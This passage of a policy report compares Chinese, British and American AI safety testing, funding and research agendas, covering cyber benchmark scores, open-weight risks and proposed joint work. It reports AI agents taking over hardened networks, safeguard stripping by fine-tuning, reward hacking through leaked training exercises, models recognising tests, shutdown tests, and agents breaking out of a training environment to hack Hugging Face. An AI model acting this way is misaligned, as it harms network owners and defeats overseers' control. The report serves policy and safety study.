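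An agent gets five attempts at each target and passes if any succeeds. Its total score is a weighted sum of its scores on the four groups, 0.2*A* + 0.3*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*D*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that is 0.118 + 0.111 + 0.040 + 0.067, or about 0.335.

| Model | Developer | Single machine (A) | Mixed network (B) | Chain (C) | Firewall (D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
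| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
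| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 0.060 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The best model broke into ten of the 17 machines it faced one at a time but struggled when it had to choose among several. No model finished the hardest chain, in which an agent uses three flaws to cross two connected networks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine and then stalled, partly because they lost track of the overall goal.

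The paper's text says that no model beat any of the firewall tasks, but its scores show three models beating one each. If the text is right, those three models' totals fall by about 0.067, and the order of the ten models stays the same. The text also calls Seed-OSS-36B the weakest performer, although two models scored lower. Perhaps the team reused passages from an earlier version. The chain scores include 0.067, which five pass-or-fail tasks cannot produce, so the team must have given partial credit.

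Liu and colleagues discuss the scores without naming a PACEbench total at which a model would cross the yellow line, so readers can rank the ten models but cannot tell which zone each is in.

The team also tested a defence in which one AI agent attacks a system and reports how it got in, another patches the flaw, and the first attacks again. A repair counts only if the attack fails and the service still works. This directly addresses TC260's concern about the lag in defences. AISI is doing similar work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how defenders can use advanced AI.

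Concordia AI tracks the trend separately with its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, an early summary of the results, reported that the highest risk index had risen over a year by 31 per cent for cyber offence, 38 per cent for biology and 17 per cent for chemistry. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The February scores are therefore already a poor guide to Chinese assessments of current models.

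### Britain's cyber ranges

British testers have moved from testing models on single puzzles to testing them on whole networks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in 2023 models could do apprentice-level cyber tasks, which take a person less than a year to learn, and that by 2025 they had begun to complete tasks that typically need ten years of experience. On a narrower set of cyber tasks, AISI found that the length of task a model can finish alone was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded that trend.

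Early in 2026 the institute ran seven models on two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network, and "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", but it did not complete "Cooling Tower". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations.

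The institute's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, went unsolved until December 2026. Its designers hardened the network and planted no way in, so an agent has to find a weakness itself. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network unaided in every run they completed, and did original security research on the way. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which few attackers would find too expensive.

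The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave the agents more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network, whereas real companies have staff who might notice an intruder. But many real networks have weaker protection than this one, and an attacker can try many of them. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* treats the result as a reason for every organisation to reassess its risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the centre wants IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours.

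AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. The rating is on OpenAI's own scale, since AISI measures capability and leaves developers and ministers to decide how to respond.

### The American assessments

CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which NIST publishes, mainly show the US government how close Chinese developers are to American ones. In July 2026 Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Also in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models.

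A lag in months is useful for comparing countries but is a poor measure of danger. A model seven months behind could be harmless or able to attack a hospital, depending on what the leading models could do seven months ago.

### Cyber tests side by side

| Tester | Task | Model access | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | PACEbench: 32 targets, from single machines to chains | Open and closed models, with agent software chosen by the laboratory | Yellow and red lines, with no PACEbench total attached | Best total 0.335; no model finished the hardest chain |
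| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tests of leading open and closed models | Open-weight models, with closed ones for comparison | None | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind |
| AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Joint cyber assessment of Kimi K3 | One Chinese model, with American closed models for comparison | None | Kimi K3 behind the leading American models |
| AISI, December 2026 | Zero Energy: take over a hardened network | Closed models with safeguards off | OpenAI's own "Critical" rating | Both GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every completed run |
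| US National Security Agency, under the June 2026 order | Classified benchmark | Voluntary, up to 30 days before wider release | Classified; models above it become "covered" | Not public |

The most obvious reason for the gap between 0.335 and "every completed run" is the age of the models. The Shanghai team's cut-off was 31 January 2026, and the models in the Zero Energy test came out months later. The gap does not show that British tests are easier or that Chinese testers underestimate the danger.

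The scoring rules also differ. PACEbench gives an agent that breaks into a machine at least once in five attempts the same credit as one that succeeds every time, while AISI counts the successful runs. An agent with a one in five chance of success on each attempt therefore has about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting that credit. PACEbench's rule makes some sense, because an attacker needs only one success, but its scores cannot be used to distinguish an occasional break-in from a reliable one, as AISI's can.

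The tests also differ in how many steps they allow an agent. Liu and colleagues stopped an agent after 80 steps on single-machine tasks and 150 on harder ones. AISI's work on computing limits suggests that these caps may have caused some of the failures on PACEbench's longer tasks.

Differences in safeguards are probably the hardest to correct for. AISI had them switched off for Zero Energy. The Shanghai laboratory tested American closed models as well as open ones, presumably through the companies' ordinary services, where a model may refuse to attack. Grok-4's total is one-sixth that of Seed-OSS-36B, a much smaller open model. Refusals or a poor fit with the agent software seem more likely explanations than lack of skill.

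Concordia AI's index raises the same problem. It rates the GPT and Claude families as consistently low risk, although they had the best PACEbench totals, so it must give credit for refusing harmful requests. An evaluator who wants to know how models behave with their refusals removed would rank the same models near the top for risk. Both rankings can be right, since the first is about the product as sold and the second is about what the model can do.

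*AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai laboratory, suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise one another's evaluation results. He did so in March 2026, at the first meeting of the TC260 working group he chairs. Countries would first have to agree at least on the budgets, number of attempts and safeguards used in the tests.

### Biology and chemistry

The biological tests use more closely matched tasks. Shanghai AI Laboratory has models find errors in laboratory protocols. A model that does this well could make up for some of the hands-on experience a would-be weapon maker lacks. AISI also tests troubleshooting, and its trends report says models now outperform experts with PhDs at it, as well as at writing protocols and answering open-ended questions.

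Even so, a person who gets good advice about an experiment still needs materials, equipment and practice to carry it out.

The laboratory also tests whether the model has hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry and, separately, whether it refuses to share it. A model that knows nothing dangerous and one that knows a great deal but always refuses may both give harmless answers, but only the second becomes dangerous when someone removes its safety training. Chinese testers' older practice of treating dangerous chemistry as forbidden content measures only refusal.

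The published Chinese evidence on biology and chemistry is getting old. Liu and colleagues updated five risk areas in February 2026, but not biology or chemistry, so the finding that most models might be yellow still dates from July 2025. The British evidence is newer but less detailed, because AISI withholds much of its method for security reasons. In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information. This matters because some developers let only approved users download such tools, and that control is weak if an agent can recreate the tool from a published description.

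CAISI's mandate covers biological and chemical weapons, but NIST's recent public model assessments deal mainly with the general and cyber capabilities of Chinese systems. Its draft guide to measuring uplift may be more useful to foreign researchers than any single score, because comparing people with and without a model works for laboratory tasks as well as hacking.

### Open-weight release

All these tests matter more when a developer plans to publish the model's parameters, which Chinese companies do far more than American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* that companies like DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai overwhelmingly dominate open models. Open release brings these companies users around the world and may bring China some goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers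 that officials in Beijing did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. When China introduced new AI export controls in October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed Chinese treatment of the risks. Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote it together as a companion to the Shanghai framework. Z.ai's business depends on open release, so the document is likely to favour open release, but its account of the technical problem is blunt.

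In the main framework, a developer handles a yellow-zone model by checking who its customers are, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring use. All of these measures require the developer to control access to the model, which it can't do once the weights are public. Safety training is then the main protection left, and training on a small number of harmful examples is enough to undo it. An attacker can get the model itself to write those examples. A company that adapts a model with ordinary data may also weaken its refusals without noticing.

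Researchers have tried "unlearning", or training a finished model to forget dangerous material. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Attackers have recovered the knowledge by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if unlearning does remove the knowledge, a user can paste it into a prompt.

An ordinary criminal doesn't need the skills to strip a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and upload the result for anyone to download. A March 2026 report on misuse by non-state actors, from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, deals with such terrorist and criminal groups. In April 2026, scientists from China and the West warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level hacking techniques within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*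 (2026).

Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test the most dangerous version of a model that a capable attacker could make, and to set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They add a fourth consideration, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the other three considerations together outweigh it. The idea is reasonable, but a published model reaches every country at once, and the framework does not specify whose resilience should count.

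Chinese and British researchers agree that filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the best defence so far. Tse and colleagues rely partly on *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper co-written by AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. It found that filtered language models resisted hostile retraining much better than models patched after training. AISI's later work on protein models gave less encouraging results on durability, so the finding may not hold for other kinds of model.

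Moonshot has tried filtering the training data of a commercial model. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the gain. This would make sense if much of a model's hacking ability comes from its programming skill, which no developer wants to filter out. Filtering may be easier in biology, because a developer can remove material on dangerous pathogens with less damage to the model's other abilities.

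Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights. Under the open-weight framework, a green-zone model can go straight to full release. A yellow-zone model should go first to vetted researchers, or stay on the company's own servers while the company evaluates the risk of publishing the weights. Z.ai took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. Citing dual-use risks, it let selected security partners test the model before giving others access, and published the weights last. The delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws that the model can find. It does not prevent misuse after the weights are published, and nothing developers discover later can move a published model out of the red zone.

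The usual defence of open release is that a model should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, publishing a somewhat weaker model changes little, and defenders gain a tool they can run and modify on their own machines. Tse and colleagues accept this reasoning and recommend lighter checks for models well behind the leading closed ones. They also concede its main weakness, that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

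The argument also assumes that criminals can use the closed models. Companies can suspend abusive customers and block requests, so a closed model that can break into a hardened network is less useful to an attacker than an open one with the same ability and no filters. AISI already had GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one could match it in early 2027. This is a rough projection from two models on one set of tests, but if it is right, there is little time to find a safeguard that lasts.

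## Checking the agendas against papers, money and staff

An agenda doesn't show whether anyone is working on the problems it lists. Listing a problem takes a government almost no work or money, but a paper takes months of work, a grant needs a budget, and a research team needs salaries every year. If a stated priority has produced no papers, grants or research teams, it is probably not a real one, unless the work is secret. Checking papers, money and staff can also reveal priorities that an agenda leaves out, such as the AI Security Institute's work on biology.

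### Counting Chinese papers

Concordia AI keeps the most useful count of Chinese research on severe AI risks. Its 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month over the six months to May 2024, up from 6 a month in the seven months before. A new edition, published in July 2026, counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

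Monthly output has therefore almost quadrupled in two years, if Concordia kept the same rules. This compares a six-month average with a single month, and monthly counts vary. If papers appeared at random at an average rate of 57 a month, most months would have between 42 and 72, and conference deadlines probably make the real counts vary more. Even 42 would be nearly three times the 2024 average, so the long-term growth is real, but the rise since June 2025 is less certain.

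The monthly count had already more than doubled by the time TC260 published its first Framework in September 2024, so the Framework cannot have started this growth. Researchers and TC260's drafters may have been reacting to the same foreign models and papers.

### What the rules leave out

For the 2024 count, Concordia collected papers and preprints to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It kept only those about large models or AI models for science, which excluded many safety papers on smaller systems. It also excluded papers on autonomous weapons and on the security of model weights, data and computing facilities. It included papers on misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and on attacks that make a model misbehave. The count therefore covers only part of *anquan*. For example, Framework 3.0 lists the theft of a model's parameters as a risk, but the count would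 not include a Chinese paper on preventing it.

Concordia then sorted the papers by subject, using categories inspired by those of the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. Alignment was the largest subject, and interpretability was much smaller than the others. Someone who had read only the Framework might have expected otherwise, because TC260 gives insufficient alignment one sentence and says more about the opaque reasoning of deep learning.

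The rules on which papers count explain part of this. *The State of AI Safety in China* notes that much Chinese interpretability research uses models too small to qualify. If 5 of 100 qualifying papers were about interpretability and the size rule had excluded another 20 interpretability papers, restoring them would raise the subject's share from 5 to 21 per cent.

The alignment category is also broad. It includes making models forget information, testing whether values carry over between languages, and getting groups of agents to follow social norms, so a large total for alignment does not mean that many Chinese researchers are trying to prove that a model is honest. Yang Yaodong of Peking University has worked on having weaker models correct stronger ones, which is closer to what Britain's Alignment Team studies.

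Concordia's list of "key research groups" grew from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. In 2024, a group qualified if one of its researchers had been among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the work, on at least three of the papers. With a fixed threshold like this, more groups will qualify as output rises, even if nobody new enters the field. Some groups are also hard to assign to one country. The 2024 list included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

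None of these totals measures quality. Concordia did find that 8 of the 11 groups had a senior researcher who had received a best-paper award or nomination at a major conference, or who ranked among the most-cited scientists in their field. It concedes that both measures are incomplete and out of date.

### The missing British and American counts

Nobody appears to have counted British or American papers by Concordia's rules, so the figure of 57 cannot show whether China is ahead or behind. A comparison would count a paper with senior authors in two countries in both totals. If limited to papers and preprints, it could also miss important work that Western organisations publish on their own websites, such as AISI's Zero Energy result and Anthropic's analysis of the July incident.

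### What London and Washington spend

Britain's figures are the clearest. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but other researchers use the same machines, so that sum does not count as part of its budget.

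The American centre has much less money. IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million. Congress provided up to $10 million, and the rest is one year's share of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Officials approved the loan before the centre was renamed, to pay for managing risk and testing models' capabilities, including those with both civilian and harmful uses. About a third of the centre's money was therefore meant for work that fit the old Safety Institute's purpose.

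The president has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. Of this, $16 million is for expansion, including faster tests of leading models and evaluations of Chinese ones. Congress may approve a different sum.

NIST gave no headcount for the centre in its March slides, but the budget sets a rough limit. IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing or contractors. Borrowed staff could raise the number a little. In the slides, NIST also asks its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, which suggests that the centre finds hiring difficult.

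IFP estimates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does to its own institute. That looks too high. Britain's government spends about £1.3 trillion a year and the US federal government about $7 trillion, so the British institute's £66 million core budget scales up to roughly $350 million. IFP may have counted more than the core budget. Even $350 million is more than 20 times CAISI's budget.

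### One comparison under three definitions

The size of the British lead depends on what counts as safety research. The table compares the two countries' annual spending under three definitions, at $1.33 to the pound.

| What counts as safety research | Britain | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control only | About $14 million | About $1 million | 14 to 1 |
| Everything the two institutes do | About $88 million | About $15 million | 6 to 1 |
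| The same, plus a tenth of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory | About $88 million | At least $32 million | Less than 3 to 1 |

The British figure in the first row comes from the Alignment Project, whose first round was worth about £27 million. Subtracting OpenAI's £5.6 million leaves £21.4 million, or £10.7 million a year if the grants last two years on average. The result still includes money from other companies and charities, but it leaves out the salaries of AISI's own alignment and control teams.

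The American figure in that row is based on IFP's estimate of what CAISI's tasks would cost with full funding. Developing evaluations and standards would take $24.6 million, running evaluations and monitoring the field $13.7 million, sharing findings and working with industry $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. Research on interpretability, control and resistance to attack falls under the $3.5 million item, which is 7 per cent of the $52 million total. Applying that percentage to CAISI's actual $15 million gives $1 million. This is probably too high, since the same item also pays for recruitment and hackathons.

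About three-quarters of the $52 million would go on building tests, writing standards, running evaluations and tracking the field. Evaluation is therefore CAISI's main subject by cost as well as by mandate. AISI's £66 million is a single total, so outsiders can't make the same calculation for Britain.

The last row is the most speculative. IFP says $84 million is less than half the budget of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so the laboratory must spend more than $168 million a year. Much of that is unrelated to AI, and the one-tenth share for testing AI systems is a guess. A fair count under this definition would also add British university grants. Still, the exercise shows how an American official could honestly cut Britain's lead by more than half just by counting work NIST already does.

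### The gap in Chinese funding figures

China has no row in the table because its government publishes no total for AI safety research. Shanghai AI Laboratory does not separate its safety work from its model-building in any public budget. CnAISDA had no visible budget of its own in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment said little had been publicly reported about the network. The one clear grant figure, Shanghai's 500,000 yuan per project, came from a call for proposals that put capability research first.

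EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received donations worth 151 billion yuan in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan went to scientific research, but nobody has separated out the share for AI safety. Nick Corvino, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money".

By law, a foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. Corvino argues that these rules, along with the way charities are funded, favour work inside established institutions. An American foundation that can support a small research group in London would therefore find it much harder to do the same in Beijing.

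Actual spending may be higher than published spending, because a state laboratory can pay its safety researchers from its general budget and a professor's salary doesn't appear under any research topic. The acknowledgements in Chinese papers might be a better source, because authors usually list their grants there. Recording which state programmes paid for the papers in Concordia's database would not give a total in yuan, but it would show whether the government chose the topics or only employed the authors.

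### Staff inside Chinese companies

There is little information on company staff. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. They are well placed to know, because they run a Chinese AI safety community whose students often work at the laboratories. But they also have a reason to report a shortage, because they want donations and plan to offer companies a team to check their training tasks.

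CMLKevin and Sun's explanation is plausible. They say project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and companies consider any delay too costly. They are particularly worried about the reinforcement learning exercises that companies buy from outside suppliers, because a flawed exercise can teach a model to cheat. Two-thirds of the exercises that Xiaomi published with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in the code's change history, where an agent could presumably find the answer. TC260 and AISI's researchers are both concerned about models that break rules to finish a task, so a few more people checking these exercises could matter a lot.

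ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is adding safety staff. TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026) described a new top-level department in August. In October the company's research unit, Seed, announced a second group, for alignment and preparedness. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays a report that this is the first such department at a leading Chinese laboratory. It is recruiting ten researchers, according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* (2026). Ten people would at least match the largest of these teams if CMLKevin and Sun are right about their usual size.

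Chinese companies also publish little about their safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the American research firm SemiAnalysis, which examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only 31 had published safety results that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and nine of those had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

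The figure is better evidence that outsiders cannot check Chinese companies' testing than that the companies did none. They file their pre-launch assessments with the regulator rather than publishing them, though those assessments mostly concern content. Counting every release equally may also lower the percentage, since companies put out many minor versions of the same model.

### How much an official agenda misses

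These comparisons all concentrate on governments, although companies and non-profits do most Western safety research. This limitation matters most for the United States. CAISI's mandate doesn't mention alignment, but American companies study it with evidence that no government institute has. Anthropic, for example, can search millions of records of its own models in use. Non-profits such as METR and Palisade Research also contribute. Anyone judging American research by the official agenda would miss most of the work on misalignment.

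No reliable figure exists for the share of technical AI safety research done outside government in the US or Britain. Counting papers would understate the work of companies that keep results private, and IFP points out that competition keeps much knowledge about the most advanced models secret. Counting staff would require deciding who counts as a safety researcher, which is hard because an engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both the product and its alignment.

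The British agenda probably gives a fuller picture of its country's work, because AISI employs many safety researchers and funds others outside it. The agenda still leaves out much of what Google DeepMind does in London.

In China, by contrast, most of the research takes place outside the ministries but inside institutions that the state funds or supports. Twenty of Concordia's 28 key groups (71 per cent) are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote roughly one in ten papers. Company teams seem small, and independent groups have little money. Public employment does not mean that the state directs the research, so Chinese official documents are not necessarily a better guide to it than American documents are to American research. Professors were writing about power-seeking models before TC260 published anything on the subject.

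## Testing which items could enter a joint agenda

Chinese and Western researchers have already agreed on AI safety research priorities twice, both times in Singapore. The Singaporean government organised the first meeting in April 2025. The resulting Singapore Consensus grouped technical work under three headings: assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and controlling it once it is in use. A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated July.

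The new edition has a fourth heading, societal resilience, because incidents kept growing despite efforts to prevent them. Its contributors also name subjects that became more urgent over the year, including misuse, especially for cyberattacks and non-consensual sexual images; open-weight models, which they place 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones; and models that undermine oversight or recognise when they are being tested. A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents. One is "least privilege", giving an agent only the access its task needs, and another is that people must be able to interrupt it.

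More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. Four of the 14 steering committee members work at Chinese universities or institutes: Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen, and Tsinghua's Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin. A fifth member, Brian Tse, runs Concordia AI. The other Chinese contributors include four researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, two from CAICT, Pan Xudong of Fudan, and staff of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. They worked with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute. The list includes nobody from CAISI, NIST or the CAC.

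"Consensus" here means that a text survived several rounds of comments. The drafters started from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and from other lists of priorities. This method favours topics that nobody objects to, and a list of priorities does not force anyone to settle the harder question of which problems should lose funding to pay for others. The contributors also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research would not have been enough.

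The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the meetings that produced the five red lines, are smaller and address governments more directly. Yao and Zhang founded them in 2023 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Its statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in English and Chinese, is mostly about terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups that might use AI to launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

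On cyberattacks, the London scientists want governments and developers to agree on thresholds of hacking ability. A model above a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay wider access. The scientists want a "legal compact" to enforce this because they do not think voluntary promises are enough. On biology, they ask developers of open models to filter dangerous material out of the training data. They also want governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.

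The English and Chinese versions of the statement differ in small ways that would matter in a negotiation. In English, states should "commit to prevention efforts", but in Chinese they should commit to working together (共同努力) on prevention. The English footnote defines non-state actors as non-governmental people and groups with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one defines them as anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking firm on a state contract could therefore count as a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one.

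Neither the Consensus nor the London statement commits anyone to act. The Singapore contributors took part as individuals, and their views are not necessarily those of their employers. The London signatories recommend measures to states and companies but accept no duties themselves. Zhou Bowen, for example, can endorse a priority in Singapore without assigning any researchers to it in Shanghai. The texts are still a good place to look for candidate items, because some of the people who would have to do the work have publicly called it worthwhile.

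### The official setting in late 2026

President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University noted that trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject, whereas an earlier round went through diplomatic and scientific channels. It predicted that the talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

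*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade consultations. However, the main American proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

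The two governments agreed to the proposal during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House called the agreement a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it an "AI Dialogue". Both promised a channel for incidents. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or includes the limit to national security that Bessent had mentioned.

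The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that China and the United States should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is close to the wording of the fifth principle in TC260's Framework. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relays Bessent's claim that the leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Xinhua's account mentions neither military AI nor a second round of the AI dialogue, which was due that month.

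The talks are vulnerable to disputes over other issues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

A dispute about distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, is closer to AI research itself. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

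China also remains outside the network of AI safety institutes, so Chinese laboratories can read the network's testing guidance but have no part in writing it.

### Five candidates against the agendas

An item should be a candidate for joint work only if both sides name it and have people working on it. The table applies this test to five items that recur in the Singapore and London texts.

| Candidate | China | Britain | United States | Researchers |
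|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that people can interrupt agents | Named by TC260 | Partly: the agenda asks whether models try to preserve themselves | Not in the mandate; CAISI has asked industry how to restrict and monitor agents | Both sides |
| Preventing unprompted cyberattacks by agents | Has its own entry in Framework 3.0 | A main subject since the July 2026 incident | Official tests measure ability; CAISI advises on incidents in testing | Both sides, but the main published tests of inclination are British |
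| Safeguards for open-weight models | Named by TC260 | Named as an open question | Not in the mandate; CAISI tests Chinese open models | Both sides |
| Detecting biological misuse by non-state groups | Weapons in Framework 1.0 and 2.0; a red line in the Shanghai framework | Absent from the public agenda, but studied | Biosecurity is in the mandate | Both sides, with much British work unpublished |
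| Classifying AI incidents | Emergency response is in TC260's fifth principle | AISI publishes reports on its own incidents | CAISI guidance; the September agreement with China | Mostly policy specialists so far |

None of the five items appears in the same form in all three agendas. The American mandate matches them least, although the US government has gone furthest in diplomacy on incidents.

### Interrupting agents

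The joint product here could be a single test procedure. A laboratory gives an agent a long, realistic task and orders it to stop at an unpredictable moment. Staff record whether it stops, how long it takes and what it leaves running, such as helper agents, scheduled tasks or copies of itself. They then repeat the test, cutting off the agent's access instead of ordering it to stop. The two versions measure different things, since an agent that ignores an order may still be easy to disconnect.

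Both sides have people who could write the procedure. Pan's team at Fudan and Shao Jing's at Shanghai AI Laboratory have both included the threat of shutdown in their self-replication tests, and Palisade Research has run its own shutdown experiment. Pan, Shao and Palisade's Benjamin Weinstein-Raun all contributed to the 2026 Consensus.

A common procedure would also let laboratories share the work of detecting refusals to stop, which may be rare. If an agent ignores the order to stop once in 500 trials on average, a laboratory that runs 100 trials has about an 82 per cent chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of missing the fault. If two laboratories each run 750 identical trials on the same open-weight model and pool the results, that chance falls to about 5 per cent. They can pool the results only if they have agreed in advance on the job, the order and what counts as stopping.

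The technical obstacle is that new models often suspect they are being tested, so an agent that passes may not behave the same way in real use. The political obstacle is deciding who gives the order. Chinese officials use "controllable" partly to mean that the state can govern a system, and British researchers would not want to help design a switch for a ministry. The procedure could avoid this problem by testing whether an authorised person's order works and leaving each country to decide whom it authorises. Engineers already write standards for emergency stop buttons without settling who owns the factory, though some will find this approach evasive.

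Of the five, sharing this item would probably help a competitor the least, because knowing how to run the test would not make its models more capable. Sharing techniques for training agents to stop on command would help a competitor more, because they also make an agent more useful to its owner.

### Unprompted cyberattacks

US and Chinese companies have both had problems with runaway agents. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes how OpenAI models broke out of a training environment in July 2026 and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Lim and Kok put the number of agents at 700. The German Marshall Fund also lists incidents involving models from Anthropic, Google and China's Moonshot. Neither government can therefore treat runaway agents as only the other country's failing.

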